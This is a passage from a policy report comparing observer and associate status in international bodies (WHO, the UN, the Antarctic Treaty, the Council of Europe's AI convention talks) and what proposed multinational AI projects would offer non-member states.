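Some of these losses began before the invitations stopped. Drun and Glaser report that even in Ma's time, WHO kept Taiwanese experts out of some technical meetings and limited what they could contribute to others. An internal WHO memo from 2010, when Taiwan was attending the Assembly as an observer, used the name "Taiwan, Province of China". The seat gave Taiwan a public platform once a year, but specialists exchange most detailed information elsewhere. A health ministry outside an AI advisor consortium might likewise gain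 more from direct contact with the consortium's technical staff than from a seat at its annual meeting.

### A resolution and a letter

Palestine's rights continue from one session to the next unless the General Assembly votes to change them, so its opponents would have to win a public vote to remove them. Taiwan's status expired at the end of each World Health Assembly and needed a new letter from the Director-General the following year. To end it, China only had to make sure that the Director-General did not send one. Nobody at WHO had to propose an expulsion or give reasons for one, and Taiwan had no decision to appeal.

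A written right partly reflects support that already exists. Palestine had 138 votes in 2012, whereas Taiwan had 13 sponsors in 2020. If the World Health Assembly had passed a resolution in 2009 making Taiwan a standing observer, China would have had to seek its repeal in 2017, and it would probably have succeeded. A formal grant of observer status did not protect Russia at CERN either, once the members turned against it. But the need to repeal a resolution would have given Taiwan time to prepare, given its supporters a chance to object, and forced the other members to take a public position, which many might have preferred to avoid.

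An AI advisor consortium would face the same choice when granting access. If an outsider's licence expired every December, one unfriendly member could end it by delaying the paperwork, especially if renewal required everyone's consent. If the licence continued until a majority voted to cancel it, that member would have to persuade others first.

### More rights and the demand for membership

Palestine's wider rights have not reduced its demand for full membership. It sought membership in 2011, a year before it became an observer state, and returned to the Security Council in 2024. The General Assembly renewed its call for Palestine's membership in the same resolution that granted the extra rights. The bids for the presidency and a vice-presidency followed within two years.

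Each gain also gave Palestine an argument for the next one. In the 2024 resolution, the Assembly pointed to the treaties and specialised agencies that Palestine had already joined, and Guterres relied on its membership in those agencies when he confirmed its vote at conferences. Israel's ambassador feared this kind of progress when he complained about the back door. A member that wants to permanently exclude an outsider therefore has a reason to resist even small concessions.

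Palestine sought UN membership before it gained extra rights as an observer, so its demand is not evidence that those rights made it want membership more. Admission would also strongly confirm that Palestine is a state, which a right to propose amendments cannot do. The European Union's extra rights did not lead to a similar campaign, but the EU had little need for one because its member states already vote in the Assembly.

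Taiwan's demands have changed with its governments and with what seemed attainable. Under Chen Shui-bian, Ma's predecessor, it applied for full membership of the UN, and Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon rejected the application. Ma's government took the observer seat instead. Taiwan has since lost that seat, and its allies in Geneva now propose only to restore it. PINA's *Taiwan is an indispensable partner in the global health network* (2024) goes further and calls for including Taiwan in all WHO meetings, mechanisms and activities. This wider access matters more to Taiwan's doctors than the seat, and a new invitation to the Assembly would not provide it if the 2005 memorandum still applied.

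## The Antarctic Treaty: opening meetings to answer critics

Palestine and Taiwan each wanted a better position in an existing organisation. In the 1980s, Malaysia and its allies went further and asked the United Nations to consider how Antarctica should be governed, which a small group of states was deciding by itself. That group opened its meetings to more states, and the campaign ended two decades later. This case is the most direct test of whether limited participation reduces criticism from excluded states, although the group made other concessions over the same period.

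Twelve states, including the United States and the Soviet Union, signed the Antarctic Treaty in 1959, after cooperating on polar research during the International Geophysical Year of 1957–58. Seven of them claimed Antarctic territory, and three of the claims overlapped. The treaty set the claims aside, banned military activity and nuclear explosions, and guaranteed freedom of research.

### Two classes of party

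Any member of the United Nations may accede to the treaty, but accession alone does not give a state a say in decisions. The consultative parties, which now meet every year, make decisions by consensus, so each of them can block a measure. Ferrada (2026), in *The 2026 Deadlock Over Consultative Status Under the Antarctic Treaty*, counts 58 parties, of which 29 are consultative: the 12 signatories and 17 states that joined later. According to the University of Bristol's *Warm Penguins*, the other 29 can take part in the discussions but not in the decisions. A non-consultative party is thus roughly an observer with a right to speak, but it is also bound by the treaty.

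To gain consultative status under Article IX(2), a state must demonstrate its interest in Antarctica by "conducting substantial scientific research activity there", such as by setting up a station or sending an expedition. Since 1998 it must also have joined the treaty's environmental protocol. The 12 original signatories keep their status without having to meet these requirements.

The treaty does not define how much research is substantial. Poland, the first state to gain consultative status by meeting this requirement, had built a station before it did so in 1977, and most later candidates did the same. A station shows that a state can supply a polar base, but it is weaker evidence of the state's research. Gray and Hughes (2016), in *Demonstration of “substantial research activity” to acquire consultative status*, found that each country's scientists published between 0.3 and 41 papers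 per station bed from 2011 to 2015.

Countries can also qualify more cheaply. The Netherlands gained consultative status in 1990 by using other countries' facilities, and Ukraine took over a British station instead of building one. But even with a borrowed base, a government has to pay for polar scientists and their travel for years, so for a poor country the test works much like an entrance fee.

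A state that joined later could in theory lose its vote if its research stopped. But Gray and Hughes point out that the treaty has no procedure for reviewing existing consultative parties, and that a state is unlikely to join a consensus against itself. Applicants therefore have to meet a research requirement that members do not have to meet again. Some consultative parties scored poorly on both the number of Antarctic papers they published and the share of their national research that these papers represented.

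A state without a vote still receives much of the scientific benefit, because the treaty provides for the free exchange of observations and results. But it has no share in making the rules for activities in Antarctica, and it cannot appoint inspectors, whom consultative parties can send to any station on the continent. In the early 1980s, the rules on mining mattered most to outsiders, and the consultative parties had not yet written them.

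### The "Question of Antarctica"

Malaysia's prime minister, Mahathir bin Mohamad, called for a "new international agreement" on Antarctica at the UN General Assembly in September 1982, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Antarctica Should Remain Off Limits to United Nations Meddling*, a paper that opposed his campaign. The following year, the leaders of the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mainly developing countries, met in New Delhi and asked the UN to study the subject. Malaysia and Antigua and Barbuda then asked the Assembly to add Antarctica to its agenda, in a letter that proposed a "truly universal framework" for cooperation (Jacobs and Omardin (1983), in *Request for the Inclusion of a Supplementary Item*). The press did not expect a major clash that year. The move might eventually lead to new international regulations, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *United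 Nations turns the heat on Antarctica's 16-nation 'club'*.

The debate opened on 28 November 1983, and the UN General Assembly's *Summary Record of the 42nd Meeting* (1983) sets out the critics' case. Malaysia's delegate praised the treaty's founders for putting their territorial disputes aside, but attacked the treaty's "two-tier membership structure". He said that a state that acceded promised to follow rules it had no part in making, and that most states could not afford the research that would earn them a vote. He predicted that few would accept "accession without representation". He also complained that information went only to the consultative parties, and not even to the treaty's other members.

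Antigua's ambassador objected that a handful of countries were deciding for everyone else in closed meetings. He also demanded that South Africa, an original signatory, be expelled because of apartheid.

The mining talks made these complaints more urgent. Malaysia's delegate cited an estimate of 45 billion barrels of oil in the continental shelf of western Antarctica alone. The consultative parties said that mining would not be practical until the next century, so the delegate asked why they were already negotiating rules for it in secret. He urged them to bring in as many other countries as possible.

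In later years Malaysia also called the treaty group a "gentleman's club" and a relic of colonialism, according to *If you can’t beat ‘em, join ‘em* (Chiang, Ferrar and colleagues, 2012), a student report that draws on the academic literature. Calling the members a club of the rich was only partly fair, since Argentina, Chile and Poland could all vote. The description fit the entry test better, because a wealthy state could meet it much more easily than a poor one.

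### New seats and new votes

The consultative parties had begun to respond before the debate opened. In 1983 they started inviting the non-consultative parties to their meetings and promoted Brazil and India to consultative status. They promoted China and Uruguay in 1985. By the end of 1986 the treaty had 18 consultative and 14 non-consultative parties, according to *Question of Antarctica reviewed for fourth time; Assembly adopts three texts* (1987).

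India's promotion probably hurt the campaign most. India had asked the UN to discuss Antarctica in 1956 and 1958, without success, and had just hosted the summit that called for a UN study. It then joined the treaty and gained a vote within a year. India could now block any mining rules it disliked, whereas under a universal UN regime it would have had one voice among more than 150.

The members probably promoted these four states partly to weaken the campaign, and the dates are consistent with that, though it is hard to say how much this motive mattered. The four probably also applied for their own reasons, since a state that wanted to influence the mining rules needed a vote before the others settled them.

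Access to documents has improved more slowly. In December 1986 the General Assembly was still asking the consultative parties to keep the UN Secretary-General fully informed. The treaty's secretariat now publishes all meeting reports on its website. It released the minutes of the May 2026 meeting in under a month, possibly its fastest publication so far, after pressure from Australia, the Netherlands and South Korea (Walters, 2026, *Antarctica’s ‘Ice Curtain’ actually cracks as secretive Treaty meeting minutes released*). But under the rules quoted by Daily Maverick (2025), every session except the opening plenary is private unless the meeting decides otherwise.

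None of this ended the campaign in the 1980s. The Assembly had adopted its first resolution on Antarctica without a vote in December 1983 (UN General Assembly, *Question of Antarctica*, 1983). Three years later it passed three resolutions by recorded vote, asking for information, a moratorium on the mining talks and South Africa's exclusion from the treaty's meetings. In June 1988 Malaysia sent the Secretary-General another statement on behalf of 19 states, including Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Pakistan (Ghazzali, *Question of Antarctica*, 1988). Brazil, China, India and Uruguay were not among the 19, none of which had joined the treaty.

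### How the campaign ended

The consultative parties ignored the call for a moratorium and completed a mining convention in 1988. The convention failed the next year, after Australia and France turned against it. Two members had stopped a project that a majority of the General Assembly could not delay. In 1991 the consultative parties adopted the environmental protocol, which prohibits commercial mining and took effect in 1998.

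At about the time the convention failed, Malaysia began to talk less about sharing Antarctica's minerals and more about protecting its environment. Chiang and colleagues date the shift to 1989. By the mid-1990s the Assembly was again adopting its Antarctic resolutions by consensus, and from 1996 it discussed the subject only every three years (Beck, 2004, in *Twenty years on*).

By then, Malaysian scientists were getting to Antarctica another way, through New Zealand, which had offered them the use of its Scott Base in 1996. Malaysia's cabinet approved their participation the following year, and research began in 1999. Mahathir visited the continent in 2002 and retired as prime minister in 2003.

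In November 2005, Malaysia proposed the amendments that ended the debate. The Assembly agreed without a vote not to discuss Antarctica at its next scheduled session, in 2008, and that the Secretary-General need not report on it again (Beck, 2006, *The United Nations and Antarctica, 2005*). The UN formally remained "seized" of the question.

In 1983, Malaysia's delegate denounced the lower rank given to non-consultative parties. Malaysia acceded to the treaty at that rank on 31 October 2011, though it hoped to become a consultative party later (The Antarctic Sun's *Growing membership*).

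### Why opposition faded

The campaign became more confrontational after 1983, despite the offer of observer seats. The seats were open only to states that joined the treaty, which Malaysia and its closest allies refused to do, so the offer did little for the states that were complaining most.

The seats may have done more to win over the states that took them than the critics who stayed outside. Beck found that non-consultative parties were as unyielding as consultative ones towards outsiders who demanded a more democratic regime, even though these critics wanted more influence for states like the non-consultative parties. But governments that joined the treaty had already decided that they could accept its rules, so they may have been loyal to the regime before they got seats.

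Malaysia took part in some of the treaty's meetings before it acceded. Chiang and colleagues, citing Beck, suggest that taking part in these meetings and in Antarctic science improved opinion of the treaty in Kuala Lumpur. The meetings may have made it easier for Malaysia to drop the subject in 2005, but they came too late to explain why the Assembly had returned to consensus in the mid-1990s.

Some of the largest developing countries were missing from Malaysia's 1988 list because they had been promoted. Brazil, China and India could have given a rival regime money, ships and diplomatic weight, but they now had good reasons to defend the existing one. Malaysia could still win votes in the Assembly without them, but the Assembly could only recommend changes to the treaty, and its recommendations had not stopped the mining talks.

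The mining ban fits the dates best. Malaysia began to change its position as the convention was failing, and the votes in New York ended within a few years of the protocol. The ban stopped the members from dividing Antarctica's minerals among themselves, as outsiders had feared they would. It also let Malaysia claim some success, and Chiang and colleagues, drawing on Hamzah's work, describe it as a good exit strategy. But the end of apartheid in South Africa removed another grievance at about the same time, and the dates alone cannot separate the two effects.

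Fatigue is a less convincing cause. Most of the conflict had ended before the Assembly moved to a debate every three years, so the longer gaps look more like a result of the settlement than a cause of it. Domestic politics had a larger role. *The development of Malaysia's position on Antarctica* (Tepper and Haward, 2005) traces Malaysia's policy partly to political concerns at home, and Mahathir had pushed the issue personally for two decades. His retirement probably helps explain why the campaign formally ended in 2005, but not why it had lost force ten years earlier.

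Observer seats alone seem to have changed few minds. The mining ban probably did most to settle the dispute, after promotion had deprived Malaysia of its most useful potential allies. New Zealand's offer of a base then gave Malaysian scientists access to the continent, which a seat at a meeting could not have given them.

An AI advisor consortium could copy the seats and the promotions quite easily, but the mining ban would be much harder to imitate. Nobody had started mining in Antarctica, so the consultative parties gave up only a distant and uncertain profit. Consortium members would have built the advisor for its answers and would be using them every day. They might still renounce particular uses, such as preparing for trade talks with outsiders, but the outsiders would then want a way to check that members were keeping the promise.

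### Blocked at the top

The consultative parties have not promoted any state to consultative status since the Czech Republic in 2014. The number of non-consultative parties has grown from 24 in 2016 to 29, and Malaysia is still one of them.

Belarus first asked for consultative status in 2019 and Canada in 2021, with nearly opposite records. Belarus has a seasonal station, but other governments question how visible its research is and how much it cooperates with anyone except Russia. Canada has no station or fully developed national programme, but it has published a lot of Antarctic science. Gray and Hughes counted 713 Antarctic papers with a Canadian author between 2011 and 2015, compared with a median of 397 for consultative parties and 153 for the Czech Republic. This count includes papers on which Canadians were minor partners, but it suggests that Canada was doing more Antarctic research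 than many of the states that now judge its request.

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, both applications became part of a wider conflict. Ukraine, a consultative party since 2004, argued that a state supporting aggression against a consultative party could not become one (Research Professional News' *Belarussian anger after Ukraine says supporting Russian invasion is incompatible*). After the 2024 meeting, the director of Ukraine's National Antarctic Scientific Center said, "Of course, we have blocked this decision". Russia and China, citing the treaty's own test, questioned whether Canada did enough research. Ferrada nonetheless concludes that the two applications, though formally separate, had become politically linked.

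The 2024 meeting's final report gave "current political circumstances" as a reason for the lack of agreement on Belarus. According to Ferrada, the official record had never been so open about world politics. The Italian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Host Country Communique* (2025) again reported no consensus on either state.

In May 2026 Japan, as host, asked the meeting to judge each applicant separately. Türkiye had now applied too, and the Lowy Institute's *Antarctic diplomacy hits another iceberg* reports that Türkiye seemed to come close to admission. But India argued that the meeting should admit all the applicants or none, according to an Odessa Journal report that gives the Ukrainian delegation's side. The meeting admitted none of the three. In its communiqué, the Japanese Ministry of Foreign Affairs called the discussions constructive and encouraged all three applicants to keep trying.

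There is a serious legal argument that the consultative parties should not have this much discretion. In slides on the Belarus case, Shibata (2024) reads Article IX(2) as giving any state that does enough research a right to consultative status, with no other condition. The parties argued over this in 1977, when Poland applied. Britain thought they were admitting a new member, while the United States thought they were only acknowledging that Poland had met the test. The American view prevailed, but the parties also decided that all of them must agree to the acknowledgement. Any one of the 29 consultative parties can therefore block an applicant that may have a legal right to the status.

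Ukraine defends its position by citing Article X, which obliges the parties to discourage activity in Antarctica that conflicts with the treaty's principles. But Belarus's support for the war is not an activity in Antarctica. Even so, few governments would willingly give a veto to a state that was helping to attack them.

This weakens promotion as an answer to critics. India got its vote within months of joining. Canada's research record is probably strong enough, but it has waited five years because of a war in which it is not fighting. A consortium that offered associates a path to full membership could make such delays less likely by letting a large majority approve each promotion. Alternatively, it could admit any applicant that passed an agreed test as a full member unless every existing member objected. Under that rule, Canada and Türkiye would almost certainly have a vote by now. Belarus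 would have one too if the other governments accepted its research, since Russia would not have joined an objection. Ukraine would never have agreed to a rule that allowed this.

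## The Council of Europe's AI treaty: non-members in the drafting room

Canada, which has spent five years trying to win a vote under the Antarctic Treaty, also had no vote in the negotiations on the first binding international treaty on AI. But in those negotiations, a few non-voting states led by the United States got much of what they wanted on the most disputed clause, which concerned private companies.

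The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, adopted the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence on 17 May 2024. The treaty obliges states to ensure that the use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council of Europe had no AI system to share, and the talks were not about jobs or contracts, so the case is evidence about information, speaking rights and influence over a text, but not about output access.

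### Who could speak, propose and vote

A Committee on Artificial Intelligence negotiated the treaty between April 2022 and March 2024. Its terms of reference, the Council of Europe's *Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)* (2021), gave each of the 46 members one vote. Canada, the Holy See, Japan, Mexico and the United States could attend without a vote because they were already observers at the Council of Europe, and Israel had a separate invitation. Argentina, Australia, Costa Rica, Peru and Uruguay joined later, bringing the number of non-member states to eleven, according to CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024).

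The Council of Europe's *Resolution CM/Res(2021)3 on intergovernmental committees and subordinate bodies* (2021) entitled these states to receive the same documents as members. They could also put forward proposals, but the committee could vote on one only if a member sponsored it. They had to pay their own expenses.

A vote mattered less in this committee than in most of the bodies described so far, because committees of its type vote only on procedure. On substance, they make a unanimous recommendation if they can and otherwise a majority recommendation that records the dissenting opinions. The Committee of Ministers, in which only members vote, then adopts the treaty. The United States therefore had no formal veto, and the members could have approved a text it disliked.

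| | Plenary meetings | Drafting group | Own proposals | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 46 member states | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| European Union | Yes | Yes | Need a member's sponsorship for a vote | No |
| 11 non-member states | Yes | Yes | Need a member's sponsorship for a vote | No |
| The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly | Yes | No | Need a member's sponsorship for a vote | No |
| Civil society and companies | Yes | No | Need a member's sponsorship for a vote | No |

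The European Union also had no vote, but the European Commission negotiated for 27 countries that each had one. The Commission could even affect the timetable. In August 2022, while the EU was still working on its own AI Act, the Commission told EU governments to stop engaging in the talks temporarily, according to a report by the news site Euractiv cited in Statewatch's *Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. Serious negotiations began only the following spring. Hoxtell's *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2025), based partly on interviews, found that the Commission and the United States dominated the talks, although the United States had no vote and did not negotiate for any country that did.

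### The closed drafting group

The committee drafted the text in a group open only to the EU and to governments that might join the treaty. Civil society organisations could attend the plenary meetings but not the drafting group. They protested, including in Access Now's *Civil Society Statement on the Council of Europe Convention on AI* (2023). Verfassungsblog's *The Council of Europe Creates a Black Box for AI Policy* pointed out that the Council of Europe had welcomed such organisations when it updated its data protection convention.

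Governments from other continents could thus help write the treaty, but the Council of Europe's own Parliamentary Assembly could not. Thórhildur Sunna Ævarsdóttir, an Icelandic politician who followed the talks for the Assembly, was among those shut out. In *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights, Democracy* (2024), she wrote that the drafting group had settled some of the last compromises, notably on the treaty's scope, too late for the plenary to debate them meaningfully.

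The United States had asked for closed drafting so that countries' positions would not become public, according to another Euractiv report, published in January 2023 and quoted by Statewatch. Euractiv wrote that the committee had taken no formal decision, but that the secretariat recorded the American proposal in the minutes as if the committee had formally adopted it. Anonymous sources told the site that Washington had pressured the secretariat, which wanted the United States to sign.

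In a list of decisions from January 2023, however, quoted in De Capitani's *The CoE Convention on AI, Human Rights, Democracy*, the committee described the closed group as its own decision and declined to revise it. The members had accepted the arrangement by then, whatever happened at the earlier meeting. They also had their own reasons for it, as officials told Hoxtell: a group of states alone would work faster, and governments would speak more frankly, since their positions had been leaking.

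The request probably came from the United States, but the members chose to grant it. Because the group's papers were classified, civil society organisations could not consult their supporters about them. They still won a few concessions, including a duty on states to assess the effects of AI systems on human rights and democracy.

### From "public or private actors" to a choice

In 2021, the preparatory committee recommended that the treaty cover both public and private actors. The first draft, the Council of Europe's *Zero Draft* (2022), followed this advice. Its Article 4 applied the treaty to AI systems "regardless of whether these activities are undertaken by public or private actors".

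The Council of Europe's *Revised Zero Draft* (January 2023) kept almost the same wording but required less of companies. States had to ensure that AI used in essential services, such as health care, housing and employment, complied with existing law insofar as that law required companies to respect human rights. The article would have added little in countries whose law required little of companies.

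At a plenary meeting around the beginning of June 2023, the United States proposed that the treaty cover only AI used by or on behalf of governments, and that each state could declare how far it would extend the treaty to AI used by others. Euractiv, in *EU's AI ambitions at risk as US pushes to water down* (2023), published the proposal's wording and reported that Canada, Israel and the United Kingdom supported a narrow scope. Hoxtell also lists Japan as a supporter. American officials argued that Congress had not yet decided how to regulate AI companies, and that the president's existing powers covered mainly the government's own use of AI.

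The EU preferred an opt-out, under which the treaty would cover private companies by default but a state could exempt its own. A government could leave its companies alone under either an opt-in or an opt-out, but an opt-in would spare it the embarrassment of publicly exempting them from a human rights treaty.

The two sides were still deadlocked in January 2024. Akin's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* (2024) reported that the United States, Canada, Israel, Japan and the United Kingdom were threatening not to sign. The drafting group reached a compromise in March.

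| Text | What it required concerning private companies |
|---|---|
| First draft, June 2022 | The same coverage as for public bodies |
| Revised draft, January 2023 | Coverage in principle, with duties that depended largely on existing law |
| American proposal, mid-2023 | Nothing, unless a state chose to extend the treaty to them |
| Final text, 2024 | Each state must deal with the risks, but chooses how |

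Article 3 of the final text applies the whole treaty to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, each state must "address risks and impacts" and file a declaration explaining how. The state can apply the treaty's principles to these companies or take "other appropriate measures", and it may amend the declaration at any time.

The first draft, for example, would have required a state to apply the treaty to a bank that uses AI to decide who gets a loan. The American proposal would have let the state ignore the bank's use of AI. The final text requires the state to address the risks and say how, but not to apply the treaty's principles to the bank.

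Hoxtell concludes that the opt-in approach prevailed. This is right about the main point, since a state has to choose to apply the treaty's principles to private companies. But the United States did not get everything it proposed, because the Commission insisted on the declaration, which prevents a government from staying silent about its companies.

### Did the United States change the treaty?

The successive drafts are the best evidence that it did. The first fully covered private companies, which most of the voting members could probably have accepted, because EU countries were already preparing to regulate companies under the AI Act. The final clause is much closer to the American proposal of 2023 than to that draft.

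The Europeans also had reason to give way, because many of the leading AI companies are American and a treaty without the United States would have had much less reach. Euractiv's anonymous source said the secretariat also hoped Washington would pay to promote the treaty abroad, as it did for the Council of Europe's convention on cybercrime. That claim comes from one person, and the wish for an American signature explains the secretariat's behaviour well enough without it.

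De Capitani lists the United Kingdom among the non-members that wanted a narrow scope, but it is a full voting member of the Council of Europe. Its written comments of September 2022 did not call for the treaty to cover the private sector, although several other delegations' comments did. So at least one voting member leaned towards the American view well before the United States presented its opt-in proposal.

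Other members cared more about how many states would join than about how strict the treaty was. Hoxtell names Germany, France, Spain, the Czech Republic, Estonia, Ireland, Hungary and Romania, and the Commission itself. They lost little by accepting a flexible text, because the AI Act would bind companies in the EU whatever the treaty required. This weakens the idea that Washington forced a bad deal on them. But they might have chosen a different clause without the United States, since the American signature was a large part of what they hoped to gain from wide participation.

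The dispute over national security suggests how far American influence went. According to Hoxtell, the United States wanted the treaty to cover national security uses of AI, partly so that governments such as China's could not join without accepting limits on those uses. EU governments had just excluded such uses from the AI Act and gave the Commission no mandate to include them in the treaty. The United States gave way, and the final text leaves them out. But De Capitani, writing before the last round, put the United States among the states that wanted the exclusion. Hoxtell's account draws on interviews and later knowledge of the talks, though officials may have had reason to present their position as more principled.

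If Hoxtell is right, the United States got its way on points the EU could safely concede, but not where EU governments refused to move. It probably did shape the private-sector clause, but a voting member and several other non-members helped it, and its opponents had their own law to rely on. Its influence did not depend on its formal status, and neither does its importance at CERN.

### What the other non-members obtained

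Canada, Israel and Japan also got a clause they could accept. They wanted roughly what the United States wanted, so it is hard to tell how much their own objections influenced the clause. CADE's *Tensions rise in Strasbourg as International AI treaty faces US corporate exemption* treated Canada and Japan, like the United States, as states whose absence would reduce the treaty's reach.

Accounts of the dispute do not mention Argentina, Costa Rica, Peru or Uruguay taking a side, and no one has traced a provision of the treaty to any of them. They may have won changes privately in the drafting group, or been content with the text. But they had much less to bargain with. Peru, for example, had few of the companies that the clause was about, so a threat not to sign would have carried little weight.

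These states had the right to read the drafts, speak and propose wording while the text could still change, which was more than the Parliamentary Assembly had. But according to the Council of Europe's *Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)*, the treaty is open to non-members whether or not they helped negotiate it. Of the eleven non-members in the talks, only Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay had signed by late October 2026.

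### A signature but no ratification

By then the treaty had 21 signatories, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, but only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May 2026. It needs five ratifications to enter into force, including three from Council of Europe members. The EU is not a member, so all three are still missing.

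The EU declared that it would apply the treaty's principles to private companies through the AI Act. Norway also promised to apply them to private actors, while Ukraine chose "other appropriate measures". A state can therefore still use the clause to bind its companies, but it does not have to.

The United States signed on 5 September 2024, the first day it could, and has not ratified. Of the signatories, only the EU has ratified, but the members had made a larger concession to secure the US signature. They weakened the clause for every state that joins, and the signature they got in return does not commit the United States to carry out the treaty. De Capitani had warned that the gamble on keeping the United States and Canada might fail. Both signed, so he was too pessimistic about that, but neither is yet a party.

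In a letter to US Secretary of State Antony Blinken, quoted by Ævarsdóttir, civil society groups had argued that if parts of the treaty conflicted with American law, the United States should take an exception for itself instead of asking everyone else to give up safeguards. The EU's opt-out would have worked in much the same way.

The members of an AI advisor consortium would also have reason to listen to a non-voting state when they wanted its signature, as the Arctic coastal states wanted China's on the fisheries agreement. But the state would have most of that leverage before it signed. The members would do better to make any concession conditional on ratification, to avoid weakening their own rules for a state that never joined.

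## What proposals for multinational AI projects offer non-members

The United States won concessions in the Council of Europe's talks because the members wanted its signature. Most states have much less to offer the builders of an advanced AI system. Four published plans for multinational AI projects, all written by researchers and none binding on governments, suggest what such states might receive. The plans describe systems that could carry out tasks as well as answer questions, so the terms would need some adjustment for an AI advisor.

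The oldest plan is Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis's *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), which proposed a single international body to build advanced AI while its members banned such work everywhere else. Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues designed a European laboratory in *Building CERN for AI* (2025), a report for the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank. They expect the laboratory to cost €30–35 billion over its first three years.

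*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) calls for a joint project by "AI bridge powers", countries with substantial AI talent and computing power but too little to keep up on their own with the United States and China. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, 2026) describes a US-led project, which it calls "Intelsat for AGI" after the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites.

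| Plan | Core | Offer to states outside the core | Votes outside the core |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC, 2023 | Every state that signs | None, and export controls on AI chips | None |
| CERN for AI, 2025 | EU and nearby states, the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Canada | Paid partial membership, limited to lower-security work | None for partial members |
| Oxford Blueprint, 2025 | AI bridge powers | A possible role as research partners | Not specified |
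| Intelsat for AGI, 2026 | The United States and eight allies | Restricted access, trade, a promise to respect sovereignty, and equity | Yes for states that buy equity, unclear for those that receive it free |

### Who may use the models

MAGIC is the harshest of the four towards states that stay out. Its benefits would go only to signatories, and members would restrict exports of AI chips, chip designs and manufacturing equipment to everyone else, so a state that refused to sign would struggle to build a substitute. In return, Hausenloy and colleagues want the founders to commit early and credibly to letting every nation join. Like ITER, MAGIC has no associate tier, but its members would want every state to join, while ITER's members can reject an applicant.

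Signatories would still have only limited access. Hausenloy and colleagues recognise that admitting everyone may conflict with security, so they suggest that many states join the ban on outside development but few take part in the most advanced research. They also propose vetting research before sharing it with other scientists, including those from signatory countries. A small signatory might receive a new cancer treatment, for example, without its scientists seeing the system that discovered it.

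The CERN for AI plan divides membership in a similar way. Full members would have votes and access to the models in the upper security tier. Partial members would pay substantially less and could take part only in lower-security work, such as cloud-based products and non-sensitive basic research. Petropoulos and colleagues compare this to CERN's own tiers, although CERN does not withhold its results from associates.

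How much a partial member gained would depend on how capable the models had become. The plan has three stages of release:

1. The laboratory would at first publish its models openly, so that anyone could use them.
2. Once open release became too dangerous, it would license them to qualified companies in exchange for funding.
3. If a model raised extreme security concerns, the laboratory would keep it and sell only its use.

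In the first stage, a state could use the models without partial membership. An AI advisor better than human experts would probably belong in the third stage, when access matters most and partial members have the least claim to it. The laboratory might sell partial members a cloud version, but the full members would decide which models were safe enough to offer this way. Universities and companies from non-member countries could join particular programmes under strict security rules, so a country might get some of the scientific benefit without paying for a government seat.

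The Oxford Blueprint says even less about non-members. Abecassis and colleagues mention "research partners" once, as the most peripheral of a range of possible roles. The founders would decide whether to license the models, run them centrally or release them openly. Members' access might depend on what they contributed, so a state that contributed nothing would have no obvious claim to access. The partnership is also meant to strengthen its members relative to "non-participating countries" as well as to the United States and China.

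This is awkward, because Abecassis and colleagues make a strong case against relying on other countries' AI. They warn that a state that depends on American or Chinese systems risks surveillance, a sudden loss of access and worse terms of trade. If it limits its use of AI to avoid these dangers, it may fall behind in business, science and defence. Kenya would face much the same choice if its supplier were a partnership of Canada, France and South Korea, though having a third option might get it better terms from every supplier.

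The memo gives outsiders one reason for hope, which is that a group whose members have different interests should find it harder to refuse everyone than a single state, which can restrict access as it likes. This is plausible, but it depends on the decision rule. If licensing to outsiders requires unanimity, as at ITER, each additional member is one more that could object. Having several owners would help outsiders more if the owners had to agree before withholding something.

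Cost is a weak reason to turn away paying users. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, a companion article to the memo on the OECD's AI policy site, compares training a model to writing a book and running it to printing copies. Training costs the same however many people use the model, and each additional user adds only the cost of running it. The members could therefore sell answers to outsiders without losing money, as long as the price covered the extra computing. If they refused, it would be for security or to keep an advantage.

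### Joining later, and losing access

The companion article also warns that countries that wait may be permanently excluded as training becomes more expensive and talent more concentrated. For a country that joins late, the rules of admission may matter more than the benefits of the lower tier.

CERN for AI proposes that an existing member act as an applicant's "champion" and handle most of the talks before the members vote. Petropoulos and colleagues took this idea from a digital economy trade agreement that includes Singapore. Applicants for partial or full membership would have to meet set criteria, which might include democracy and human rights, with stricter standards for full members. Changing the expansion policy could require a supermajority of all full members and a separate supermajority of the founders. The founders as a group could then block a change, but one hostile government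 could not, whereas under the Antarctic Treaty a single government can block a state's promotion. The plan sets no timetable for moving from partial to full membership.

Petropoulos and colleagues also want clear rules for punishing members, which they think international organisations often lack. Penalties would range from suspended voting rights, through restricted access, to expulsion. Grounds for expulsion would include passing on technology without permission and "deliberate obstruction" of the laboratory's mission. The first is reasonably clear, but the second could cover much ordinary political disagreement. A partial member would have no vote to lose, so any serious penalty would have to restrict or end its access.

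Forethought's plan is more open to new full members. Any government, including China's, may join if it buys equity and accepts the rules. Existing members would need a two-thirds majority of votes to exclude a willing investor. The obstacle for most states would be money, and Forethought has a separate offer for those that do not invest.

### What "good standing" would bring

Under the draft treaty in Forethought's note, a non-member is in good standing if it has verifiably not tried to train an AI model with more than 10²⁷ computing operations without the project's permission, and has not launched cyber attacks or taken other aggressive action against members.

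In return, it would receive:

- a share of the project's profits, through equity that it does not have to buy;
- the right to pay for restricted access to the project's models over the internet;
- the right to trade in products that AI has made or that relate to AI;
- a promise that members will not use AI to violate its sovereignty or persecute people on its soil;
- a "fair share" of resources that become newly valuable.

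The note's main text describes the access as cheap, but the draft treaty promises only that states may buy it, and only for models that the project has decided to make generally available. Only members would have the right to buy the most advanced chips, so non-members in good standing would have access to AI but be poorly equipped to develop their own. A state that lost its good standing would also lose the benefits that come with it, and members would stop all AI-related trade with that state.

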